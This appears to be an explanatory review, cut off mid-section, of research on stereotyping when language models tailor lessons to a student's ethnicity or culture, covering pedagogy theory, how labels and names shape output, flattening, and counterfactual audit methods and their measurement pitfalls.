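# Stereotyping When Language Models Tailor Lessons to a Student's Ethnicity or Culture

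## What fitting lessons to a student's culture means, and what makes content a stereotype

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are programs that produce text in response to a written request. Teachers and education companies use them to rewrite lessons, exercises and feedback for particular students. Sometimes the request mentions a student's ethnicity or culture, in the hope that the material will suit the student better. It may, but the model may also rely on a stereotype of the group and produce a lesson that has little to do with the student. Education researchers were debating that risk decades before language models existed, and most of the useful vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

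Suppose a teacher asks a language model for a fractions problem for a Mexican American student in fifth grade. The problem could be about a family who make 24 tacos for a birthday party with a piñata, with the student working out how many are left after the guests eat three quarters of them. Or it could be about a skateboarding clip that lasts three quarters of a minute, with the student working out its new length after it is trimmed to two thirds of the original. The clip problem suits one particular girl, who films her friends skateboarding and edits the clips on her phone.

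Both problems have valid answers (six tacos and half a minute). But only someone who knew the girl could have written the skateboarding problem, because the request gives only a grade, a topic and the name of an ethnic group.

A problem about tacos isn't necessarily a stereotype. If a student spends her Saturdays helping at an aunt's taco stand, the taco problem may well be the better choice for her, especially if it uses quantities she handles there. Whether a cultural detail is a stereotype depends on whether it came from the student or from a belief about people like her.

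### Why teachers want cultural fit

The main tradition behind such requests is culturally responsive teaching, which builds on students' own experience, language and community knowledge while keeping academic expectations high. Gloria Ladson-Billings set out an influential version in 1995, called culturally relevant pedagogy. She wanted students to succeed academically, stay competent in their own culture, and learn to look critically at the society around them. Geneva Gay's work is the other usual reference. Because high expectations have been part of the idea from the start, an easier worksheet with familiar names doesn't count as culturally responsive teaching.

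Luis Moll and colleagues added the concept of funds of knowledge, which are the knowledge and skills that students' households and communities already have and that a teacher can use in class. Because a fund of knowledge belongs to a household, a teacher has to find out what it contains and can't infer it from the student's ethnic group.

*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) summarises research on how an unfamiliar setting can make a word problem harder. To solve a word problem, a student first builds a mental model of the situation and then works out which quantities matter. Making sense of an unfamiliar setting leaves less working memory for the mathematics. In one problem from the paper's material, the tooth fairy pays a girl $5 for her first lost tooth, $1 for each of the next three, and half as much for each of the last two. A child who has never heard of the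 tooth fairy has to work out why the girl is being paid for her teeth before starting the arithmetic. The paper also discusses belonging, since a problem set in someone else's culture can make a student feel that it was written for other children. Studies disagree about how much a more familiar setting improves learning.

The teachers studied in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) wanted language models to help them brainstorm activities that would connect abstract concepts to their students' everyday lives. They often had to rework their prompts or add local knowledge themselves before they got anything usable.

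Fitting lessons to a student's culture is difficult partly because "culture" covers very different things. In 2014, Zaretta Hammond distinguished surface culture from deep culture. Surface culture is what is visible, such as names, food, dress and festivals. Deep culture is the norms, values and ways of communicating behind them, such as whether a child expects to question an adult. The taco problem uses only surface culture. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics has cautioned that instruction must go beyond names, food and festivities. Gómez Marchant and Hardison, two mathematics education researchers, warned in 2024 that language models can show "a dangerous surface-level approach to culturally relevant pedagogy".

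Drawing on deep culture isn't necessarily safer. "Mexican American families value cooperation" is as much a generalisation as any claim about tacos, and it is harder to check. A teacher who believes it may also change how a child learns, whereas a belief about tacos only changes what the problem mentions.

### Traits or practices

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, applied to a person because they belong to it. The belief need not be hostile, and it may be true of the group on average. Essentialism is the stronger belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature that explains how they think and behave. For example, a teacher who assumes that a Mexican American girl will enjoy a problem about tacos is stereotyping her. It would be essentialism if the teacher thought she works best in groups because that is how Mexican Americans are.

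*Cultural Ways of Learning* (Gutiérrez and Rogoff, 2003) probably gives the clearest argument against building lessons on such beliefs. It criticizes the study of "cultural learning styles", a well-meaning attempt by researchers from the late 1960s onward to describe minority children respectfully, in terms of differences instead of deficits. Schools then treated the differences as fixed traits, so that children supposedly learned holistically or analytically, cooperatively or alone, according to their ethnic group. A few studies even prescribed a time of day and a seating arrangement for each group.

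Gutiérrez and Rogoff instead proposed treating culture as a repertoire of practices, meaning ways of doing things that people pick up by taking part in their communities' activities. Members of the same ethnic group take part in different activities and to different degrees, most people belong to several communities, and all of this changes over a lifetime. A student's experience with these practices can therefore explain how she approaches a task in a way that her group label alone can't.

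In Gutiérrez and Rogoff's best example, children who had recently immigrated from rural Mexican communities more often watched an event closely, without pressing adults to explain it, than did children whose families had come from Europe generations earlier. Gutiérrez and Rogoff explain the difference by what the children were used to doing, rather than by a "visual" style shared by Mexican children. Rural Mexican communities often include children in adult work and social life, where children learn by watching. European American communities tend to keep children out of adult activities, so those children get used to asking for explanations. Both explanations fit the data, but the one based on experience implies that a Mexican American child who grew up without that kind of involvement may not watch in the same way.

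Gutiérrez and Rogoff explicitly reject the conclusion that this makes ethnicity irrelevant. Ethnicity, race and language have long influenced which practices people get the chance to take part in, and people can't simply opt in and out of them. They also note that refusing to discuss cultural difference has often meant treating the dominant group's practices as the norm. The tooth fairy problem is a decent example, since it mentions no ethnic group but relies on a custom that only some children grow up with.

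The two views of culture lead to different replies to the opening request. If culture is a trait, "Mexican American" is enough information, and a better reply is one with more, or more accurate, Mexican content. If culture is a repertoire of practices, the label supports at most a first guess, which somebody has to check. Gutiérrez and Rogoff give the example of a new teacher in a low-income African American neighbourhood who has read Carol Lee's research, which used "signifying" (a ritual wordplay of clever insults) to teach literary metaphor. The teacher may wonder whether it would work in this class too. Before building lessons on it, the teacher needs to understand the practice and find out whether these students know it. In the fractions problem, the equivalent check is to ask the girl what she does at weekends.

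This takes more work than the trait approach, which Gutiérrez and Rogoff concede is attractive because it seems simple. They also concede that researchers in their own tradition had not yet worked out how to describe what members of a community have in common. They support their case with conceptual argument and observational studies, and report no trial in which lessons based on practices beat lessons based on traits. Even so, it seems hard to deny the narrower point that an average difference between groups doesn't tell a teacher what one child knows.

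Research on fitting problems to students' hobbies defines "something she does" more precisely. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures. Depth is how closely a problem matches the way students use quantities in the activity. A problem about changes in a student's own follower count on Instagram is deeper than one about Instagram's revenue. Grain size is how finely the problem fits the student's interest. Giving a baseball player a swimming problem because both activities are sports is a coarse fit. Ownership concerns who chose the connection, which could be the student, the teacher, a curriculum writer or the language model.

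The taco problem does badly by these measures. It fits an ethnic group of many millions of people, it has no known link to anything this student measures or counts, and the model picked the topic.

In the study, seven middle school teachers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rewrite problems for 521 students. The teachers tended to write for broad interests, while students often wanted specific references. The interests were topics like sports and social media, so the result applies to ethnicity only by analogy. But if "video games" is too broad for a child who cares about one game, an ethnic label is presumably even broader.

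It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a real lesson is well tailored or stereotyped. MarketBeat carried a 2025 news story about a teacher at a dual-language school in Dallas who had ChatGPT build a geometry lesson around soccer and translate it into Spanish. The lesson included a project in which students would design their own field with rulers and protractors. A soccer lesson for a class that works partly in Spanish looks a lot like a taco lesson for a Mexican American child. It is good tailoring if the teacher chose soccer because these students play and follow it, but the worksheet would be the same whatever the reason.

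### Four faults that need different checks

People use "stereotyped" for several different failures. They are worth separating, because a check that catches one can miss the others entirely.

The simplest kind of stereotype is a false claim about a group. Suchdev and Lovato asked three models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in their mid-2025 versions) to adapt American maths problems for students in India, Pakistan and Italy. In versions for Pakistan, an Easter egg hunt became an egg search competition on Eid, though egg hunts are not an Eid tradition. Anyone who knows the festival can catch this error from a single problem, but a teacher who doesn't may find it plausible.

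A generalisation can be true of a group and still be wrong for a particular student. The finding about rural Mexican children was accurate for the children in the study. Suppose a model used it to cut the spoken explanations from a lesson for the girl with the skateboarding clips, whose family has lived in a Chicago suburb for three generations. Somebody would have to compare the lesson with the student to find the error, because the claim about the group would pass a fact-check.

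Content can also stereotype a group by repeating a narrow picture of it. One problem about tacos does little harm, but if every problem for Mexican American students in a year involves tacos, piñatas or a boy named José, the whole class learns that this is what being Mexican American amounts to. Each problem could be accurate and even suit the student who got it, and a teacher reading only one worksheet can't see the pattern. Suchdev and Lovato found that adapted problems had less variety in names, foods, places and other details than the originals in all 21 combinations of language and model. The drop was largest for personal names.

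The last fault is unequal quality of teaching, which may involve no cultural content at all. Gutiérrez and Rogoff cite a 1988 classroom study in which a teacher justified making some students share textbooks on the ground that "Hispanics are cooperative children". The belief sounds like praise, but it left those children with fewer books. The two fractions problems above are also unequal. The taco problem asks for a fraction of a whole number, while the clip problem asks for a fraction of a fraction, which American schools usually teach a year later. If a model regularly gave the first kind to students with a Mexican American label and the second kind to everyone else, the difference in level would matter more than the tacos, and replacing the tacos with pizza would not fix it. Detecting this requires comparing what different students receive for the same request.

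### How many teachers tailor materials with AI

Using AI to adapt lessons is common in the United States. A Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of 2,232 public school teachers in March and April 2025 found that six in ten had used an AI tool for work that school year, and 28% used one at least monthly to modify materials to meet student needs (Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*). Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found that 62% of 545 teachers had used AI for their work. Of those users, 40% had made custom learning plans for students at different skill levels, or about a quarter of all teachers surveyed. Growth seems to have stopped for now. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reported that educators' use had held steady over the past year.

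Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, found in early 2026 that only 18% of these teachers had received formal guidance from administrators. Among teachers with formal or informal guidance on modifying student materials, 58% said it encouraged them to use AI.

Ipsos asked about tailoring to skill levels and Gallup about tailoring to "student needs", so neither gives the share of teachers who mention a student's ethnicity or culture in their requests.

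## How ethnicity and culture enter a request and shape the text

A teacher can tell a language model a student's ethnicity most directly by typing a label, such as "The student is Hispanic". But the model can respond to ethnicity even when the teacher never mentions it, because it can also get this information from a profile in the school's software, the student's name, the language or country the teacher asks for, or the student's own writing.

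### Labels, profiles, names and places

A prompt can state a student's ethnicity in one sentence. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models for feedback on the same 600 essays, changing only a short description of the student, such as "The student is Asian." Such labels can affect how a model justifies its judgements. *Beyond the Score*, a conference paper from April 2026, compared how ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V2 scored 652 pieces of adolescent writing with and without demographic information. When the models had this information, they often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression.

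Stored profiles are harder for a teacher to notice. Tan and colleagues point out that education companies now have access to databases linking test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to race and family income. If a tool copies such a profile into each request, the model receives the student's race even though the teacher didn't type it.

Language models can often infer a person's ethnicity from their name, at least when asked to guess. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, infer the race of voters in Florida and North Carolina. The best result was 84.7% correct, compared with 68.2% for the standard statistical method, which combines a surname with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes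 a similar test with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so random guessing would score 25%. The models still outperformed the standard method on voter files that Alabama and South Carolina never post publicly, so they probably weren't just recalling the records.

A teacher may include a student's name without asking the model to infer anything from it, though. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) comes closer to that situation. In one experiment, researchers put racially associated first names into 211 short biographical texts and gave models 39 yes-or-no labelling tasks. Across 19 models, changing the name or dialect in a text shifted the labels towards stereotypes. Labelling a text differs greatly from writing a lesson, however, and Tan and colleagues found that names affected essay feedback less, and less consistently,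 than explicit labels did.

Naming a target country or language in a request works much like labelling the student's ethnicity or culture. When Suchdev and Lovato asked models to adapt maths problems for Pakistan, the country's name alone led the models to mention Eid. A request for a Spanish translation is less specific, since the child could be from Mexico, Cuba or Spain.

Most audits state the student's identity outright, which makes it easier to identify what caused any differences in the output. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) does this. It acknowledges that real systems may not receive the information this way, but argues that models can infer identity from educational data anyway.

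### What a student's writing gives away

Some of the early evidence for that defence comes from Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* They trained XLNet, an older language model, to score student essays, then checked whether they could use the model's internal numbers to predict who had written them. They found traces of differences between demographic groups in those numbers.

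Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 and asked whether each writer was a native English speaker. GPT-4o gave a definite answer for almost every essay and was right 82% of the time on average. Always answering "native" would have scored higher, because about 90% of the writers were native speakers. The exception was a set of essays on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. GPT-4o was right on 86% of these, against 75% for always answering "native", so it does seem to detect something. When asked about gender, it gave a definite answer for only 8% of essays.

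GPT-4o also scored the essays in a separate session. It made larger scoring errors for non-native writers whom it had correctly identified as such. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a link between recognising a group and treating it differently. But essays with the clearest signs of a second language may be harder to score, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Race is harder to infer from an essay. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays with the same score, each set written by students from one of five racial groups. The models had to name the group and then write new essays in the same style. They named the right group for about a third of the essays that the researchers kept, compared with a fifth expected from random guessing. GPT-4 tended strongly to answer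 "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", whatever the true group. A small model that the researchers trained for this task did only modestly better than always answering "White" (52.5% against 44%).

A student's essay is probably better evidence of her first language than of her race. The racial guesses could still do harm. If a model acted on guesses like GPT-4's while writing lessons, many students would get lessons based on a stereotype of a group they don't belong to.

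### Why a label changes the text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, based on all the words so far, and then picking one. It learned those probabilities from an enormous amount of text. Including the phrase "Mexican American" in a request changes which words are likely to come next, depending on what tended to surround the phrase in that text.

People seldom mention someone's ethnicity unless it is relevant to what they are writing. Someone writing about Day of the Dead will probably say that a family is Mexican American, but someone writing about skateboarding videos has no reason to. The label therefore appears mostly alongside whatever sets the group apart. The training text also includes Mexican American children who skateboard, but usually without the label, so including it in a request does little to make the model more likely to mention skateboarding.

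Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. The term comes from grammar, where English plurals usually carry a mark (the "-s") and singulars don't. In 1982 Linda Waugh applied it to social categories, noting that American texts usually mention White people without stating their race but often state the race of everyone else. A text singles out a marked group as different. It treats an unmarked group as the normal case and leaves it unnamed.

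Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, applied this idea to language models. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write 2,700 short portraits of imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They treated White people and men as the unmarked groups and looked for words that were significantly more common in portraits of marked groups. For Latino portraits, these included "heritage", "family", "culture", "music", "dancing" and "community". The words that distinguished White portraits were mostly plain physical description, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". A simple classifier correctly identified the group described in 96% of GPT-4 portraits, even after the researchers removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender.

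The prompts also labeled White people as White, so the presence of a label alone can't explain the gap. The gap seems to depend on the associations each label has in the training text.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' portraits with ones that Black and White Americans had written from the same kind of prompt. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the people did, but only words that sound neutral or flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic". One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid insults. OpenAI's published guidance for people rating its models' answers mentioned text that denigrates a protected group, but praise for a group's strong family values would pass that check. Cheng and colleagues offer this explanation only as a conjecture, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it reduced bias in the models they tested.

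The same pattern appears with nationalities. *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete sentences about a neighbour from one of 110 countries and regions, such as what the neighbour probably eats for dinner. For Asian, Eastern European and African-Islamic countries, the models tended to put "traditional" before answers, in up to 30% of cases for Llama 2 and almost 100% for GPT-4. They also tended to explain foreign terms in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)" for an Algerian neighbour. An Algerian child doesn't need harira explained, so the explanation implies a reader from somewhere else.

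Latin American countries were among the least marked in Mistral's answers, close to English-speaking and Nordic ones. Different non-Western labels may have different effects, and so may "Mexican" and "Mexican American."

When the researchers left out the nationality, GPT-4's and Mistral's answers overlapped most with their answers for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. Removing labels may therefore not solve the problem, because a request without a label still produces a lesson set in some culture.

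### Tracing the associations to training text

*CULTURE-GEN* gives only mixed support for the assumption above that the associations come from training text. It tested whether a model gave more varied answers for countries that appeared more often alongside the topic in a large public collection of web text. The correlation was positive for Mistral on food, clothing and exercise, but negative for Llama 2 on every topic. The collection wasn't the exact training data of any of the three models tested, so the disagreement is hard to interpret.

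Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* by using OLMo-7B, whose training text is public and searchable. They collected the model's answers about food and clothing for the same 110 cultures. For each item, they counted the training documents that mentioned it close to a culture's name, in a passage mainly about that culture. They classed an item as memorised for a culture if far more of these documents linked it to that culture than to the others.

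By this test, 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items were memorised associations, such as miso soup for Japan. Many others were generic, like chicken or rice, which the model offered for more than half of all cultures. It also gave one culture's items to another, for example by putting a Korean neighbour in a kimono. The egg hunt at Eid looks like the same kind of error, although nobody has traced it. Cultures that appeared rarely in the training text had fewer memorised items, and some had none.

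This is probably the best direct evidence that a cultural label leads a model to produce whatever most often appeared beside that label in its training text. But it comes from a small model completing sentences, and a current model writing a whole lesson has far more information about most cultures. That should reduce factual errors, such as putting kimonos in Korea. It won't necessarily reduce stereotypes such as tacos in lessons for Mexican American students, because that association is accurate.

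### Flattening

Text about an ethnic group is often written by outsiders, and web pages rarely state the writer's ethnicity. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model asked to speak as a member of a group will therefore tend to give outsiders' views, a problem they call misportrayal.

To test whether models answer more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members, researchers recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers for White people, non-binary people and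 people with impaired vision that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 57 of 72 comparisons. The effect was not as consistent for Black and Asian people, and the study had no Hispanic group. For ethnicity, the evidence that models answer like outsiders is therefore currently weaker than the argument that they do.

Flattening is the loss of variety within a group. As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of the training passages about Mexican American dinners mention tacos, 20% tamales, 15% enchiladas, and 5% each of seven other foods. A model that chose foods in these proportions would put tacos in 30% of its problems about dinner.

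Developers can change the proportions with a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures favour options that are already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At zero, it always picks the most likely option.

| Food | Share of passages | Share of lessons at temperature 0.5 | Share of lessons at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
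| Tacos | 30% | 53% | nearly 100% |
| Tamales | 20% | 24% | almost none |
| Enchiladas | 15% | 13% | almost none |
| Seven other foods together | 35% | 10% | almost none |

Seventy percent of the passages were about something other than tacos. At a temperature of zero, almost all of that variety would disappear, and tacos would appear in nearly every lesson unless something else in the request pointed to another food.

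The 30% was probably too high to begin with, because of markedness: people write about the tacos and not about the frozen pizza. If these families actually eat tacos at 5% of dinners, markedness would raise that to 30% in written accounts. A model that always chooses the most likely option would then pick tacos nearly 100% of the time.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that actually came next and so, they argue, favors the most common answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model scores best under this objective when it matches the true proportions, with tacos at 30%. Some of the narrowing presumably happens when the model picks its words, as in the table, or in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which Wang and colleagues exclude from their argument.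 They found that raising the temperature reduced the flattening but didn't remove it, so the choice of temperature isn't the whole explanation either.

They also object to the label itself, because including an identity in a request implies that it should affect the answer. A teacher who adds "she is Mexican American" may mean it as background, but a model trained to follow instructions will probably treat it as part of the assignment.

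### Nationality inside Gemma 3 4B

Researchers have also looked for group identity in the numbers a model computes before producing each word. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) lists the words most closely tied to internal units that respond to Black identity. Mississippi, Jamaica, Nigeria, Memphis and jazz all appear for the same few units. If that is typical, a label for Black Americans would also activate associations with places and music that have nothing to do with most Black students.

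Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, studied Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that Google released in 2025. They asked it for 270 introductions to research articles, mostly about academic writing and engineering education. Half the prompts gave the model a British persona and half a Chinese one, with the same topics for both. While Gemma wrote, the researchers recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each word or piece of a word. They averaged these over each text and trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the persona's nationality from the averages.

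The probe worked best at layer 18 of 35, with 96.8% accuracy in cross-validation, and it correctly classified all 54 texts in a separate test set. When the researchers shuffled the nationality labels, accuracy fell to 50%, as expected. A classifier that used only the words of the finished texts did no better than chance. The researchers also compared grammar and tone, including how often the texts hedged their claims, and found no significant difference between the full British and Chinese texts. Differences appeared only at the positions with the strongest probe signal, where the British texts had slightly more hedging and the Chinese texts had more words like "globalization" and "international".

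Jackson and colleagues seem to overstate their findings when they conclude that Gemma carries cultural assumptions that a student or teacher couldn't detect by reading. Every prompt stated the nationality, and a model's hidden states draw on the whole prompt at each step, so the probe may largely have recovered a word the researchers put there. The researchers acknowledge that a probe shows only that information is present, and they didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the text would change. It is also unclear how a student would be harmed if the finished texts don't differ.

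The study can't settle what happens in classroom materials, because it covers one small model writing academic prose for adults, with two nationalities and one text per prompt. It also compared the finished texts mostly on grammar and tone. That comparison could miss stereotyped content, like a set of maths problems in which every Mexican American child eats tacos.

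## How stereotyping in generated lessons is measured

Whether two sets of lessons look different depends on what a researcher measures, such as words, reading levels, names or substitutions. Each measure picks up some kinds of stereotyping and misses others.

### The counterfactual test

Most of these studies use a counterfactual test. Researchers run the same request many times, changing only the student's stated identity, and compare the outputs. Any consistent difference must come from that change.

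The difference has to be consistent because language models pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model puts tacos in 30% of problems for a student labelled Mexican American and in 10% of problems for a student with no label. A teacher who generates one problem of each kind has a 27% chance of seeing tacos only in the labelled one and a 7% chance of seeing them only in the unlabelled one. The other 66% of the time, she sees no difference. With 600 problems of each kind, she should find tacos in about 180 of the labelled problems and 60 of the unlabelled ones, which is too big a gap to be luck.

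Tan and colleagues checked how much text their comparison needed by repeating it with 100 essays, then 200, and so on. With 300 essays per label, about 90% of the 20 words that best distinguished each label were statistically significant. The share reached 100% only with all 600.

A single pair of explanations can also make the gap between students look larger than it usually is. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) includes two explanations of the same physics problem that Qwen 2.5-32B, a 2024 model, wrote for a privileged and a disadvantaged student in India. The reading levels of the two explanations are 10.24 school grades apart. Across the study, the average gap between the most and least privileged profiles was at most 2.55 grades.

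Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, so repeating a request produces the same text. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* used this setting and varied the subject instead, having models write explanations on 207 subjects. However, this setting can make a model look more stereotyped than it would be in ordinary use, as in the earlier taco example.

Researchers also have to decide what to compare a label with. Tan and colleagues used three versions of each request: one with a marked label such as "Black", one with the label "White", and a baseline with no label. The baseline matters because the White label also changed the feedback somewhat, so comparing only Black with White would miss any change that both labels caused.

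Changing only the label is harder when a student's profile has many parts. Gupta and colleagues described each Indian student by eight attributes, including caste, income and language of schooling, and tested 100 of the 5,184 possible combinations. They balanced the sample only roughly, so the low-income profiles could still differ from the high-income ones in other ways. This design can show how disadvantages combine, but it isolates the effect of each one less cleanly.

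### Words that distinguish two labels

To find out which words a label makes more common, Tan and colleagues used a method that the political scientist Burt Monroe and colleagues published in 2008. It starts from the odds of a word, meaning the number of times it appears divided by the number of all other words. The log-odds ratio is the logarithm of the odds under one label minus the logarithm of the odds under the other:

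$$\delta = \log\frac{a+p}{A+P-a-p} - \log\frac{b+p}{B+P-b-p}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the word's counts under the two labels, and *A* and *B* are the total word counts under each. The terms *p* and *P* come from a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds the same imaginary text of *P* words to both sets. Each word is as common in that text as it is in the two sets combined. This keeps a rare word from looking important just because it happened to appear under only one label.

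The z-score then divides the result by its uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a+p}+\frac{1}{b+p}}}$$

As a made-up example, take 10,000 words of feedback under each label and an imaginary text of 1,000 words.

| Word | Uses under "Hispanic" | Uses under "White" | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| family | 60 | 20 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| heritage | 3 | 0 | 3.04 | 1.2 |

"Heritage" has the larger ratio, but three uses could easily be due to chance, and its z-score is below the usual threshold of 1.96. Tan and colleagues kept words that passed this threshold and appeared at least 30 times. They then removed words about the essay topics and words that were significant for only one model, merged near-synonyms and took the top 20.

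Their concentration score is the percentage of words in a piece of feedback that are on this list, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic:

$$C = 100 \times \frac{\text{words on the list}}{\text{all words counted}}$$

In feedback with no label, words from the "Black" list made up 1.037% of all words, averaged over the four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models). Adding the label raised this by 1.872 percentage points, to about 2.9%.

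Some of that rise would appear even if the label had no effect, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback that they then scored. Suppose each of 1,000 words appeared about 50 times under each label, with only chance differences between the labels. The 20 words with the biggest lead under one label would average about 62 uses there and 38 under the other. They would appear about 50 times in unlabelled feedback, so their use under the first label would seem to have risen by 24%.

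That is far below 180%, and the built-in part shrinks with more text, so most of the reported rise is probably real. Choosing the words from half of the essays and scoring the other half would remove the doubt.

The rise is harder to interpret because the "Black" list includes "great", "our" and "personal" as well as "stereotype" and "systemic". A rate of three listed words per hundred therefore does not measure how often stereotypes occur, and someone has to read the feedback to see how the words are used.

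The lists also depend on the assignment. Half of the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about a landform on Mars. When Tan and colleagues analysed the two halves separately, the top words for racial and gender labels overlapped by only 24–38%, compared with 63–72% for labels about achievement, learning needs or motivation. They point out that many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms. Still, using one of these lists to score feedback on a history essay would be unwise.

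### Gaps in difficulty

Counting words won't necessarily reveal that one group gets easier work. To test for this, *LLMs are Biased Teachers* had models choose among ready-made explanations at several levels of difficulty, or write an explanation whose reading level the researchers calculated. Averaging over many subjects gives each group a score, *F*. The paper then compares groups within a category, such as race or income:

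$$Z = \frac{F - \text{average of } F}{\text{standard deviation of } F}$$

The average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) are calculated across the groups in the category. Mean Absolute Bias is the average size of *Z*, ignoring its sign. Maximum Difference Bias is the highest *Z* minus the lowest.

If a model writes at grade 9.0 for one group and 9.1 for another, the average is 9.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the two values of *Z* are −1 and +1. Mean Absolute Bias is then 1 and Maximum Difference Bias is 2. If the model instead writes at grade 6 for one group and grade 12 for the other, the average is 9 and the standard deviation is 3, but the values of *Z* and both bias scores are the same as before. This happens because the formula divides each group's distance from the average by the standard deviation, and with only two groups those two quantities are always equal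 in size.

Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem. Unless all three scores are equal, Mean Absolute Bias for three groups always falls between 0.82 and 0.94, however large or small the gaps are. With more groups it can go much lower, so comparing categories with different numbers of groups is risky. The published version of *LLMs are Biased Teachers* reports the highest Mean Absolute Bias for income and the lowest for sex or gender and race or ethnicity, and the number of groups in each category may partly explain this order.

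All of this assumes the researchers used the formula as printed. The paper's appendix gives no other definition, and only the researchers' code could show whether they divided by something else. The paper also ran a Friedman test, which checks whether the groups' ranking is more consistent across subjects than chance would produce. A significant result is good evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

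Gupta and colleagues adopted both measures, but their results don't match their published formulas. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.33 for American students described as able-bodied and at grade 10.57 for those described as disabled. With two groups, the formulas should give 1 and 2. The paper lists 0.38 and −0.38, although subtracting the lowest value from the highest can't give a negative number. Each group is exactly 0.38 from the midpoint between them, so these figures seem to be plain differences in grade levels. Scores with the same name in the two papers probably can't be compared.

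A simpler measure is the gap itself, which is 0.76 grades in this example. Gupta and colleagues also give Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the spread among individual explanations instead of the spread between groups. Here d is 0.38, which implies that explanations for the same kind of student typically varied by about two grades. A d of 0.38 is usually considered small to medium. Unlike the other two scores, d grows when the gap grows.

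Researchers can't tell from these numbers alone whether a gap is a stereotype. Mean Absolute Bias is the same whether a model gives Black students harder or easier lessons than White students, so researchers need to check the direction separately. Reverse bias is a difference that goes against the usual stereotype.

### What a reading level leaves out

When a model writes its own explanation, both papers judge its difficulty by reading level. One of the formulas they use is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

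$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* averages three similar readability formulas, including one that counts words of three or more syllables and one that counts characters per word. Each formula had a correlation above 0.96 with the average, so combining them adds little new information.

These formulas measure the length of words and sentences. Compare two versions of the fractions problems from earlier:

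- "Ana's family makes twenty-four tacos. The guests eat three quarters of them. How many are left?"
- "Ana's clip lasts three quarters of a minute. She trims it to two thirds of that. How long is it now?"

The taco problem scores at about grade 4.2 and the clip problem at about grade 0.6, mainly because "family", "twenty-four" and "tacos" are longer than most words in the clip problem. But the clip problem is harder to solve. Readability formulas are unreliable on texts this short, and even on longer texts they don't measure mathematical difficulty.

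Reading-level scores don't measure whether an explanation is correct, as two physics explanations printed by Gupta and colleagues illustrate. The version for the privileged student scores 18.66, a postgraduate reading level, and the version for the disadvantaged student scores 8.42. Both make the basic mistake of finding the voltage across a capacitor by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200, which doesn't work for alternating current (the right answer is about 173 volts).

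The choosing task is better in this respect when it uses competition maths problems that already have a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. A model that keeps picking level 2 for one group and level 4 for another is clearly giving the second group harder problems. But the task measures only which existing problems a model selects, not what it writes when a teacher asks for a new worksheet.

Even a perfect measure of difficulty wouldn't show which level is right for a student. Gupta and colleagues say they make no claim about which level is best for learning. The case against the gaps they found is that the model had no evidence about the students' ability.

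### Variety

Diversity collapse is a fall in the variety of names, foods, places and practices across a large set of outputs. Suchdev and Lovato measured it with Shannon entropy, which depends on how many different items appear and how evenly they are spread:

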